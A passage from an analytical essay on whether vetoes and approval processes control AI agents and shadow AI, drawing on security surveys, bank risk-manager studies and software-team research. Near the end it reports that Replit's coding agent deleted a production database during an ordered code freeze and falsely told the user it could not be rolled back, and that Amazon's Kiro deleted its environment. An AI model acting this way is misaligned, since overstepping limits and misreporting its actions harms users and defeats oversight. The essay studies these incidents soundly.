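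Some evidence on consent screens and keys comes from Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking the applications employees use and analyzed activity at its customers. According to a summary in TMCnet (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools most commonly connect to a customer's productivity suite, which typically includes mail and documents, as well as to code repositories and other systems. Passwords, keys and similar secrets made up 48% of the sensitive data the software detected, and financial information made up 36%. The 48% includes secrets shared by accident, such as a password in pasted code, as well as keys handed over deliberately. Nudge Security also says only that its data includes tools that companies may not have formally approved, so the figures mix shadow AI with ordinary use.

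Averages like these can hide large differences between companies. Cyberhaven (2026), another security vendor, tracked data movements by hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies. A small but growing group of companies used dozens or hundreds of AI tools, while others remained cautious or had barely begun to use them.

According to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (2026), the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven checked its own traffic in the autumn of 2025 and found that staff had uploaded personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites. Most of the data came from departments that provide care and support, and it included documents under the Dutch Youth Act. Dutch media later put the total at more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council banned public AI websites on October 23, the day it reported the leak to the data protection authority.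 The ban could not undo earlier uploads, so the council asked OpenAI to delete the files, but as of June 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed that it had.

### What security staff, employees and leaders report

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes security practices, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered AI agents at their organization that they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software for finding such agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

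The 82% is the share of organizations that found at least one agent they hadn't known about. An organization with a single forgotten test script counts the same as one with fifty agents in its payment system. Organizations that search harder will find more, so some of the remaining 18% may not have looked. Of the respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half must have been highly confident and also found an agent they hadn't known about. Some may have become confident because they had found the missing agents, but the figures are a reason to be skeptical when a company says it has a complete list.

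Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%), while 40% found them in purchased software with built-in automation. Employees who write scripts usually have technical access already, so there may be no consent screen or administrator to stop them.

The survey also covered what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, for example if the refund agent paid $200 when its limit was $50. At 38% of organizations a human has to approve the action, at 24% the system must log it, and at 11% the system blocks it automatically. Only the automatic block stops the payment without anyone's attention. Required approval can also stop it if someone reads the request, while a log entry only helps people trace the money afterward. None of these controls helps with agents that nobody knows about, unless the payment system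 itself enforces the limits.

The security team can still refuse an unapproved agent when it finds one, but by then clerks may depend on it and their manager may defend it. Klotz and colleagues list four outcomes after IT discovers a shadow system: closing it, taking it over, sharing responsibility for it, or leaving it with the business. Only 3% of the works they reviewed dealt with closing one. Companies seem poorly prepared to shut down agents. In the alliance's full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. An agent that nobody uses may therefore keep its access credentials.

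The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a separate poll of 445 professionals in late 2025, which the security vendor Zenity paid for. In that poll, 54% estimated that their organization had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. A security analyst who finds an agent without an owner can probably shut it down with little argument, but may not know what will break.

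For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March. Of the workers, 52% said they had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security, and 24% said they did so regularly. The 52% figure is an average across countries that ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States. All the workers surveyed had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the share among employees in general is probably lower.

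Okta contrasts the 52% with the 90% of executives who were confident they could see which AI tools their organization uses. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Okta did not match the workers to the executives' companies, and because an executive can know that staff use unapproved tools without being able to control that use.

Among the workers who had used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already did it and considered it normal. Slow or difficult approval was a reason for 57%, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6% said they had not known that they needed approval, which suggests that another reminder about the policy would change little. In the older study, most violators did not know the rules. The difference may be because companies have talked so much about AI since. The answers fit the prediction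 that slower approval leads more people to bypass it, but people who break a rule have an obvious reason to blame the rule.

Leaders hide their use of AI more often than other staff. Ivanti, which sells software for managing company devices, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals and 2,400 office workers in February and March 2026. In Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026), 42% of organizational leaders kept their AI use secret, compared with 23% of everyone else. This is in line with the company's survey from a year earlier, *Nearly a Third of Employees are Keeping Their AI-Driven Productivity a Secret* (2025).

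A leader may hide even their use of an approved chatbot to seem more capable, and 52% of the leaders who hid their use said they wanted a "secret advantage". But when the tool is unapproved, a leader's secrecy weakens a veto more than a clerk's does, because leaders usually have access to more data and their teams copy them. A head of sales who quietly uses an agent the CISO has vetoed gets the same result as one who openly overrules the CISO, but leaves no record of an override for the board to ask about.

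Ivanti also found that government, healthcare and education have both the highest rates of unsanctioned AI use and the lowest rates of employer-provided tools. Employers in those sectors may refuse AI without offering an alternative, which would push staff toward their own accounts. They may also differ in other ways, such as having less money for software. Even at companies with AI policies, only 24% of employees said people follow them very consistently.

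### Bans on OpenClaw

Employers began to ban OpenClaw by name in early 2026. In February, the South Korean technology companies Naver (search), Kakao (messaging) and Danggeun (a used-goods marketplace) told staff, including developers, that they were restricting it. Kakao said that it wanted to protect its information and that the rule covered its internal network and work devices, according to Financial News (2026). The companies also moved to block the agent on their networks, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea*.

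Digital Today reports that Kakao has meanwhile made its platform for outside developers work with OpenClaw. This use carries a different risk, because users connect their own agents to Kakao services such as its calendar and maps, while an employee's agent on a work laptop could read Kakao's files.

Smaller employers issued bans too. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* told staff not to install or use OpenClaw on any company device or in any company-managed environment, effective immediately.

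In China, central authorities tried to limit the use of the AI agent OpenClaw while several local governments promoted it. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office devices, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that the devices could be checked and the software possibly removed. Reuters noted that the local governments were promoting the agent at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people, including office workers, lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday that month to have engineers install it on their laptops.

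There is little public evidence on whether staff obeyed any of these bans. The Chinese notices relied partly on employees reporting themselves, which is least likely to work with those who most want to keep the agent. Digital Watch says that OpenClaw's use kept growing despite the warnings, but it is describing users in general, not staff at the companies that banned it. The closest evidence is a survey about AI tools in general, reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026), in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using tools that their employer had banned. The survey doesn't show how many would have used the tools, or how often, without a ban. For example, a ban that halved the use of OpenClaw at Naver could count as a success even if hundreds of employees ignored it.

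### Whether blocking drives use out of sight

Many people in the industry think that blocking AI tools makes matters worse. "If you block things, you are just blocking visibility," Amar Akshat, the chief architect at the payments company Paysafe, told Prince. On this view, a clerk who finds the agent's website blocked at work will photograph the complaint with a phone instead, and the security team will have no traffic records of it. Simcox's company gave its staff ChatGPT early because it expected that they would otherwise find a tool themselves. Prince writes marketing content, and the article also quotes an executive from Okta, which sells tools for finding agents. But Klotz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion before any of these products existed. They thought it unreasonable to ban shadow IT completely, given its benefits, and warned that employees may get around technical monitoring.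 They added that strict bans may make more sense for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses.

Whether visibility is better than a ban depends on how many harmful uses the security team stops. Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved agent and 10 of them would cause harm with it. If the team can see all 100 and stops 8 of the 10 in time, 2 harmful uses remain. If a ban hides everyone who ignores it, it leaves fewer harmful uses only when fewer than 20 of the 100 ignore it, assuming that careless users are no more likely than others to do so. If the team stops only 3 of the 10, the ban is better as long as fewer than 70 ignore it. Many teams are probably closer to the second case, since 59% of the organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on unknown agents monitor them mainly at intervals. This comparison leaves out the value of harmless uses, which a ban also stops.

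The best reply to Akshat is that an organization can enforce a refusal without relying on employees to obey it. A clerk can ignore a written policy against connecting a mailbox to an agent, but the connection will fail if the mail system gives tokens only to approved applications. Palo Alto Networks makes a similar case for lists of approved software on laptops, which it sells tools to enforce, and claims that they can completely shut down risky unapproved software with little disruption. That claim is too strong, because a list on a laptop does not block an agent in the cloud or a new feature inside an approved program.

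People who disagree about whether companies can block unapproved AI tools are each partly right, because they tend to have different uses in mind. Access controls cannot stop a clerk who can read a complaint from retyping it into a phone, and blocking AI tools may well lead employees to hide that use. But an agent that pays refunds has to reach the payment system, and the company controls access to that system. It can refuse tokens, restrict keys and require a company device without knowing which agent the clerk has chosen.

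An agent that works through a clerk's own login on a company laptop is the hardest to block, because the payment system cannot easily tell the agent from the clerk. The company can still limit what the login allows. If a clerk may pay up to $500 per refund with no daily limit, an agent that makes 200 bad payments of $500 costs the retailer $100,000. With a daily limit of $1,000 per clerk, the retailer loses at most $1,000 a day until someone notices. Finance could set that limit without knowing about the agent, and it would also reduce losses from dishonest clerks.

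## Whether a risk manager's veto changes results: evidence from banks

Banks can measure the effect of a veto more easily than companies deploying AI agents can, because banks make thousands of similar loans and can see within a few years which borrowers have stopped paying. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) compares mortgages made with and without a risk manager's veto at a major European bank, using a change in the bank's rule on which mortgages needed the manager's approval. Across about 75,000 applications, involving a risk manager cut default rates by more than half.

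### How the mortgage veto worked

Berg's 2014 working paper describes the procedure. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details. Software turned these into a rating, from 1 for the safest applicants to 12 for the riskiest, and calculated the loan as a percentage of the home's value. If the rating was good or the percentage was low, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. The software rejected the worst applications, fewer than 1% of the total. The rest went to a risk manager, who made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

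The bank paid loan officers by the volume of their lending. Risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults, so the two had opposed tasks of the kind Dewatripont and Tirole recommend. Risk managers could have avoided blame by refusing nearly every application, but they were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share. They accepted about 80% of the applications they saw.

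The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They relied on electronic copies of the documents and on calls or emails with the loan officer. In one case, they refused an applicant whose rental income appeared twice on the form. In another, a young couple on temporary contracts applied for a €500,000 loan. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw top grades from leading universities, and approved the loan.

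### Two ways to isolate the effect

About 3.2% of the loans that risk managers approved went into default, compared with 2.8% of those that loan officers approved alone. Risk managers saw the riskier applications, so the higher rate doesn't mean their reviews did harm. To measure the effect of the reviews, Berg had to estimate how the same loans would have turned out without a review.

Until April 2009, risk managers reviewed only loans larger than the value of the home, which the bank could make because it sometimes financed taxes and fees too. In May 2009, the bank extended reviews to some smaller loans, mainly those worth 90–100% of the home's value to applicants rated 6 to 8. The table shows default rates in that size range for applicants on either side of the new rating cutoff. Default means that within 24 months the borrower was 90 days behind on payments or had become unlikely to pay.

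| Applicant's rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36% (no review) | 4.36% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.15% (no review) | 2.54% (reviewed) |

The second column of figures illustrates a *regression discontinuity* design. Applicants rated 6 are slightly riskier than those rated 5 and should default a little more often, as they did in the earlier period. Once risk managers reviewed them, they defaulted less often. If nothing else changes at the line between the two ratings, the reviews probably caused the drop. Berg fitted a trend on each side of the line, using 4,013 loans with ratings close to it, and estimated that review reduced the odds of default by 66%. Because defaults are so rare, the estimated reduction in the default rate is nearly the same.

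*Difference-in-differences* compares the change over time in a group that a rule affects with the change in a group it doesn't. Default rates fell for almost everyone after May 2009, so the reviews cannot explain the whole drop from 14.15% to 2.54% among applicants rated 6. The rate for applicants rated 5, whom the new rule did not affect, fell by 53%. If the rate for those rated 6 had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 6.6%, but the actual rate was 61% below that. Berg's full estimate, from 31,603 loans of all kinds, was that the reviews reduced the odds of default by almost 60%.

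This method assumes that default rates in the two groups would have moved together without the new rule. Before May 2009, they were roughly flat in both groups, and the extra fall among newly reviewed loans came suddenly that month. Something else could have helped riskier borrowers at the same time, but it would not easily explain the drop between neighboring ratings.

The comparison of neighboring ratings has a different weakness, since loan officers might have altered applications to avoid review. The bank had kept their first entries, so Berg could sort loans by their original ratings. The estimated reduction in defaults fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though the estimate became less certain. Berg also checked with bank staff that the cutoff for review did not affect pricing or anything else. Together, the two methods provide strong evidence that the veto reduced defaults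 at this bank, though they cover only one product during and just after a recession.

### Refusals, or the presence of a reviewer

In May 2014, Berg told a conference in Chicago that risk managers work like the devil's advocate, the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. The Church rarely rejected candidates because the official's presence made the candidates' supporters behave. Similarly, a loan officer who expects a risk manager to ask about repair costs may drop a weak application or fix it before the risk manager sees it.

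Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose 5% of a group of loans would default without review, and review halves that to 2.5%. If risk managers refuse a fifth of the applications and affect defaults in no other way, the refused loans must have a default rate of 15%, six times that of the rest. Risk managers would need great skill to pick these out using mostly the loan officer's own information, so some of the improvement probably came from loan officers changing what they submitted. Direct evidence of this is thin, and Berg's slides mark the material on acceptance rates and repeated attempts as work in progress.

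Berg tested two other explanations. If risk managers helped simply because they were more experienced, they should have helped inexperienced loan officers most. If loan officers were going easy on existing customers, reviews should have mattered more for those customers. He found neither pattern, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

If Berg is right, a count of refusals would understate these risk managers' influence, as it can a CISO's.

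### What the veto cost

Only 28% of the applications that needed a risk manager's approval led to a loan, compared with 43% of the others. Refusing a fifth of applications would by itself lower the share from 43% to about 34%. The rest of the gap may exist because the customers differed, or because some went to another bank while they waited.

Refusing a loan is worthwhile only if it would have lost money. Berg roughly estimates that 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted over two years, although the formula in the working paper gives 10%. The bank expected to recover about 70% of the value of reviewed loans that defaulted, so even at a 10% default rate it would have lost about 1.5% a year on the refused ones. Its margin was roughly 1%, so refusing them still looks slightly better than lending.

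The economist Bob DeYoung, who commented on the study at the conference, was not surprised by the direction of the result. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, he asked why the bank did not simply change how it paid loan officers. He answered that paying by volume makes sense in a sales business, so a bank may do best to let some people sell and pay others to catch the mistakes. Pay does affect loan quality. Agarwal and Ben-David's *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* found 28% more defaults among loan officers with stronger incentives to lend, and the extra loans lost money. A veto is probably worth less where proposers bear the losses themselves, as Fama and Jensen's hypothesis implies.

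DeYoung also pointed out that the bank introduced the rule in a downturn, when defaults were very high. It had not done so during the preceding boom, perhaps because the refusals would then have cost more than they saved. He also wanted to know what happened to the bank's earnings, growth, mix of loans and staff turnover, which Berg's data could not show. Defaults still fell, but these objections make it harder to say whether the bank as a whole was better off. It would be similarly hard to judge a security review that halved incidents but also drove the best developers to leave.

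### Re-entering an application until it passes

A rule that sends only risky cases to a reviewer depends on honest information about which cases are risky. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank. Software made the decisions, and no risk manager reviewed individual applications. Loan officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the entries and try again. They earned bonuses for lending more and lost nothing when a loan defaulted.

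Loan officers made 442,255 attempts, or 1.83 per application. The bank's ordinary records kept only the last attempt for each application, but one risk management system stored them all, and most loan officers did not know this. In May 2009, for example, a customer with debts of €23,000 asked to borrow €4,000, and the software rejected the application. The loan officer raised the monthly income entered from €1,900 to €1,950 and lowered the debt figure to €10,000, and the application passed. The loan officer then changed the debt figure to €19,000, which failed, changed it back to €10,000, and made the loan.

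Many corrections could be honest, so Berg and colleagues looked at which applications were changed and whether those loans defaulted. In January 2009, the bank had tightened the worst acceptable rating from 14 to 11 but left the loan officers' targets unchanged. Applications that first scored 12, which now failed by one notch, went through an average of 0.83 more attempts than before. Among loans that just passed at 11, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of the others. Quick changes predicted more defaults than slow ones. So did lowering the figures for debts and costs, which a loan officer can do by leaving something out. If the changes had mostly been honest corrections, the final rating should have predicted defaults better than the first one, but only the first rating was informative, not the later change to it.

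The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and loan officers with poor results did more of it toward the end of the year.

A company that sends only "high-risk" agents to its security team may face a similar problem. Suppose the online retailer's sales team reports on a form that its agent can make payments, learns that this means a six-week review, and changes the answer to "recommends payments", although the agent still pays refunds. This is an analogy, since the study covers loan officers, not agent builders. The incentive to alter entries was also stronger at the bank, where a bad rating meant certain rejection. In the mortgage study, a bad rating led to a review that four in five applications passed, and altered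 entries made little difference to the result. Teams may therefore describe their agents more honestly if they expect a quick and fair review.

The consumer loans also suggest some defenses. Loan officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that loan officers couldn't edit. The retailer could likewise read an agent's permissions directly from the payment system instead of asking the sales team. It could also keep every version of the form and look closely at answers that changed just enough to avoid review.

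### Requiring a chief risk officer by law

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required many American banks to add risk oversight. Publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer, the executive who heads the risk function. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tested whether these requirements made banks safer.

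The study used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to add a risk committee with banks that already had one. The main measure of risk was the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns. It fell from 2.9% before the law to 1.6% afterward at banks that already had a committee, and from 2.6% to 1.7% at banks that had to add one. If the committees had reduced risk, it should have fallen more in the second group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and a comparison of banks just above and below $10 billion in assets also found no effect.

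Banks that had to add a chief risk officer appeared to become riskier compared with banks that already had one, by 23% of the typical bank's volatility. This effect disappeared when Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009. The crisis had hit the banks that already had such an officer harder, so their risk fell more afterward.

The result for officers rests on only four banks that had to appoint one and 19 that already had one. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above and below it. The committee sample was larger, with 14 banks that had to add one and 38 that already had one, but it could still have missed a modest benefit. One measure did suggest a benefit, as the estimated probability of default within a year fell more at banks that had to add a committee. According to the paper's conclusion, this difference disappears when the crisis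 years are excluded, but one of its tables still shows a significant fall.

A later version with data to 2018 reached the same overall conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports results from 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest. The 120 versions reuse many of the same banks, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate studies would be.

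### Standing inside the bank

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how much influence the risk function had at 72 American banks, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. Four of its six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

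Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller losses on their shares' worst days during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many banks had given the chief risk officer little standing. Across all years of the study, that officer was among the bank's five best-paid people only about a fifth of the time.

This is weaker evidence of cause than Berg's, because banks chose their own risk functions. A cautious bank may both pay its chief risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer's rank could reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli think this probably explains part of the link between rank and risk. They compared each bank with itself over time and ran further tests, and the results suggest that caution does not explain the whole link.

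Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found no reduction in risk at banks that added a risk committee because Dodd-Frank required it. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had a lower risk of extreme losses, especially when the committee's members knew more about risk, but not smaller everyday swings in their share price. In interviews, committee chairs described active monitoring but said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. Chairs are unlikely to describe their own committees as passive, so their complaint about time is probably more reliable than their account of active monitoring.

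### Why the results differ

The mortgage study and the Dodd-Frank study tested different powers, which could explain why they seem to disagree. In Berg's study, software sent risk managers every application that met the rule, and they decided on each loan. The Dodd-Frank requirements that Balasubramanyan and colleagues list cover expertise, meetings and reporting lines, and none lets a chief risk officer block a transaction. The same researchers suggest that some banks may have filled the posts without giving them any power, though they wonder whether supervisors would have allowed it.

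The studies also measure different outcomes. A risk manager can prevent a bad mortgage without visibly affecting the share price of a bank with $50 billion in assets. A chief risk officer might also find that the bank has been too cautious in some areas, so good oversight could increase measured risk. The banks that stood to gain most from a risk committee may already have had one, which would leave little for the law to improve.

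Oversight may also make other people careless. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks made more use of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. The three researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks because their organization has done something responsible. A head of sales might similarly stop worrying about the refund agent once the company has appointed a chief AI officer.

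I would put more weight on the mortgage study, which has thousands of cases and a clearly defined power to refuse.

Together, the studies suggest that a company gains more from letting someone veto particular agents than from creating a senior post with general responsibility for AI.

### From mortgages to agents

Some features of the mortgage veto would be easy to copy. The retailer could set its identity system to withhold credentials from any agent that can make payments until the CISO approves the agent, so the head of sales could not skip the review. The CISO could also commit to approving most well-prepared proposals within two days. It is much less certain that copying these features would halve the losses from agents.

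Default is a single outcome that the bank recorded in the same way for every loan. AI agents can fail by paying fraudsters, leaking data or annoying customers, and companies have no agreed way to combine these failures into one measure. The retailer could measure fraudulent refunds, but that would not help it compare a refund agent with one that writes code.

Companies also have far fewer agents than banks have loans. Suppose 5% of unreviewed agents cause a serious loss and review halves that rate. A study would need about 900 reviewed agents and 900 similar unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 0.5% of unreviewed agents cause a serious loss, it would need about 9,400 of each. Even the smaller study would need more agents than the average organization in IBM's survey expected to have by 2027, and many of an organization's agents will do quite different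 jobs.

Individual actions are far more numerous. If a supervisor must approve every refund above $200, the retailer can compare fraud among paid refunds just below and just above that amount. A sudden drop at $200 would suggest that the supervisor is catching fraud. A cluster of refunds at $199 would suggest that somebody has learned the threshold, as the loan officers did. Berg's method therefore fits the approval of single actions better than the decision to deploy an agent.

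Mortgages also change less after approval than agents do. The loans in Berg's study had fixed interest rates, and neither the loan officer nor the risk manager monitored the borrower afterward. A borrower might lose a job, but the bank was still lending to the same person. At the pace of model replacement that IBM found, a typical agent would be running on a new model well before the end of the 24 months over which Berg counted defaults. A single decision at approval was enough to reduce mortgage defaults, but a single decision at release may do much less to prevent problems with agents.

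A company could test whether reviews reduce its losses from agents by introducing the reviews in stages. If customer service started reviews in January and purchasing started in July, the company could compare how losses changed in the two departments during the first half of the year. Comparing only two departments would give a rough answer, but several companies that define a loss the same way could combine their results.

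## Approvals inside software teams

At one bank, an outside veto more than halved mortgage defaults, but evidence from software development seems to count against outside vetoes. When a developer at the online retailer rewrites part of the refund page, somebody usually has to approve the change before it reaches production, the live system that customers use. Some companies send such changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team. Others rely on automatic tests and peer review, in which a teammate reads the code. Many developers think that boards make releases slower and no safer.

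### The case against outside boards

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, has probably collected the most data on this. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of surveys of more than 31,000 technology professionals. The report groups teams by how often they release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach production, what share of changes fail, and how quickly they recover from failures. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, elite teams release many times a day, fewer than 15% of their changes fail, and they recover within minutes. Low performers take months to release a change, 46–60% of their changes fail, and they take weeks to recover.

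DORA found that teams were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA also tested whether formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes, which is the main reason to have a board, and found no evidence that it was.

The figure of 2.6 partly reflects how DORA defines performance. Two of its four measures concern speed, and a board that meets every two weeks slows releases by design. A company that deliberately gave up speed for safety would score badly on both speed measures, even if it became safer. The failure rate matters more here, and DORA argues that boards can raise it, because teams that have to wait release their changes in large batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong. Its data supported this explanation.

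None of this shows what would happen if a company abolished its board. DORA acknowledges that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so failures may lead to boards rather than the reverse. Old, tangled software could also lead to both failures and boards, since it breaks easily and makes managers nervous. The same people described the approval process and the results, and a frustrated developer may be harsh about both. A company could run a stronger test, modeled on Berg's, by sending only changes above a certain size to its board and comparing failures on either side of the cutoff.

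A second survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, found no link between sending every change to a board and availability, business results or failure rates, but it found a strong link between effective change management and availability. This suggests the narrower conclusion that the problem may be reviewing every change, however trivial. The bank's risk managers, by contrast, saw only the riskier loans.

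DORA does not oppose vetoes in principle. It agrees that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and it wants a teammate to approve each one. That teammate can refuse, although both people probably answer to a manager who wants the refund page finished before the holidays. DORA's current advice still gives the board a say in business decisions that trade speed to market against risk, such as whether to let an agent pay refunds at all. The survey results are good evidence against making a board read every code change, but they provide little evidence on whether the CISO should be able to refuse the refund agent.

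### When AI writes the code

The 2019 findings come from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. DORA (2025) surveyed developers again in June and July 2025, when at least nine in ten respondents used AI at work. AI use was now associated with teams releasing more changes, whereas a year earlier it had been associated with fewer (RedMonk, 2025). But it was still associated with more instability, and Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, likewise describes higher throughput that often comes with less stability. DORA says AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the problems of struggling ones. These are correlations too, and a team under heavy pressure might both adopt AI quickly and break things.

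Peer reviewers have to check the extra code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which write code and run commands. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and 55% found large changes hard to review. DORA recommended automatic tests and peer review in place of boards, but only 38% of the developers relied on automatic tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 21% relied on another developer. The researchers did not aim for a representative sample, and a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, who may have no colleague to ask. Still, a company that cites DORA's 2019 findings to abolish its board should first check that its teams do the peer review and testing DORA recommended.

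### Replit and Amazon

A coding agent with access to production can do damage before any reviewer sees its code. In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds applications from users' instructions, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. It was the ninth day of his project, and he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reports.

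Replit had given the agent access to the production database by connecting development sessions directly to it. Lemkin had not realized that development and production shared a database. He was the customer, the builder and the risk owner, but he could only tell the agent not to make changes, and nothing in the software enforced his instructions. Replit's engineers could have denied the agent this access when they designed the product.

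Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised better recovery tools and a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database. Replit therefore gained most of the power to refuse agents access to production databases, and it now uses that power by default for every customer.

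The Amazon incidents are harder to interpret because the company disputes the press reports. In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. Amazon blames a person who had misconfigured access, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

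Both accounts may be true. Whoever set up the engineer's role also gave Kiro its access, perhaps without thinking about agents. IMDA's rule of thumb, that an agent should have no more permissions than its user, would not have helped, since the user had too many. The engineer could have refused approval when Kiro prompted for it, unless someone had switched the prompts off. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which gave colleagues a veto, but The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

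Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

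Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. This would give senior engineers a veto, but they may not have time to use it well. A senior engineer who reviews five such changes a day from each of eight colleagues would need nearly seven hours a day to spend ten minutes on each change. A junior engineer could also avoid the rule by not mentioning that AI had helped, much as employees use unapproved tools. And if Amazon's explanation is right, the company would do better to limit how far any single mistake can spread.

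The reported rule also shows why DORA's correlation is hard to interpret. A survey of the company that spring would have found both serious outages and a stricter approval process, but the outages happened before the process became stricter.

### Approving one action at a time

The person using the agent has the smallest veto, which covers single actions. Before a coding agent runs a command that could affect other systems, it may stop and ask the user to approve or reject it. How often it asks depends on how much it may do without asking. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without internet access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the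 sandbox and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user for approval.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Many users stop reviewing individual requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of agent work between user messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But the most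 common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections, and the next was that the agent was slow or doing too much. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Most interruptions therefore probably concern the quality of the work, so the higher rate among experienced users is weak evidence that they are watching for danger.

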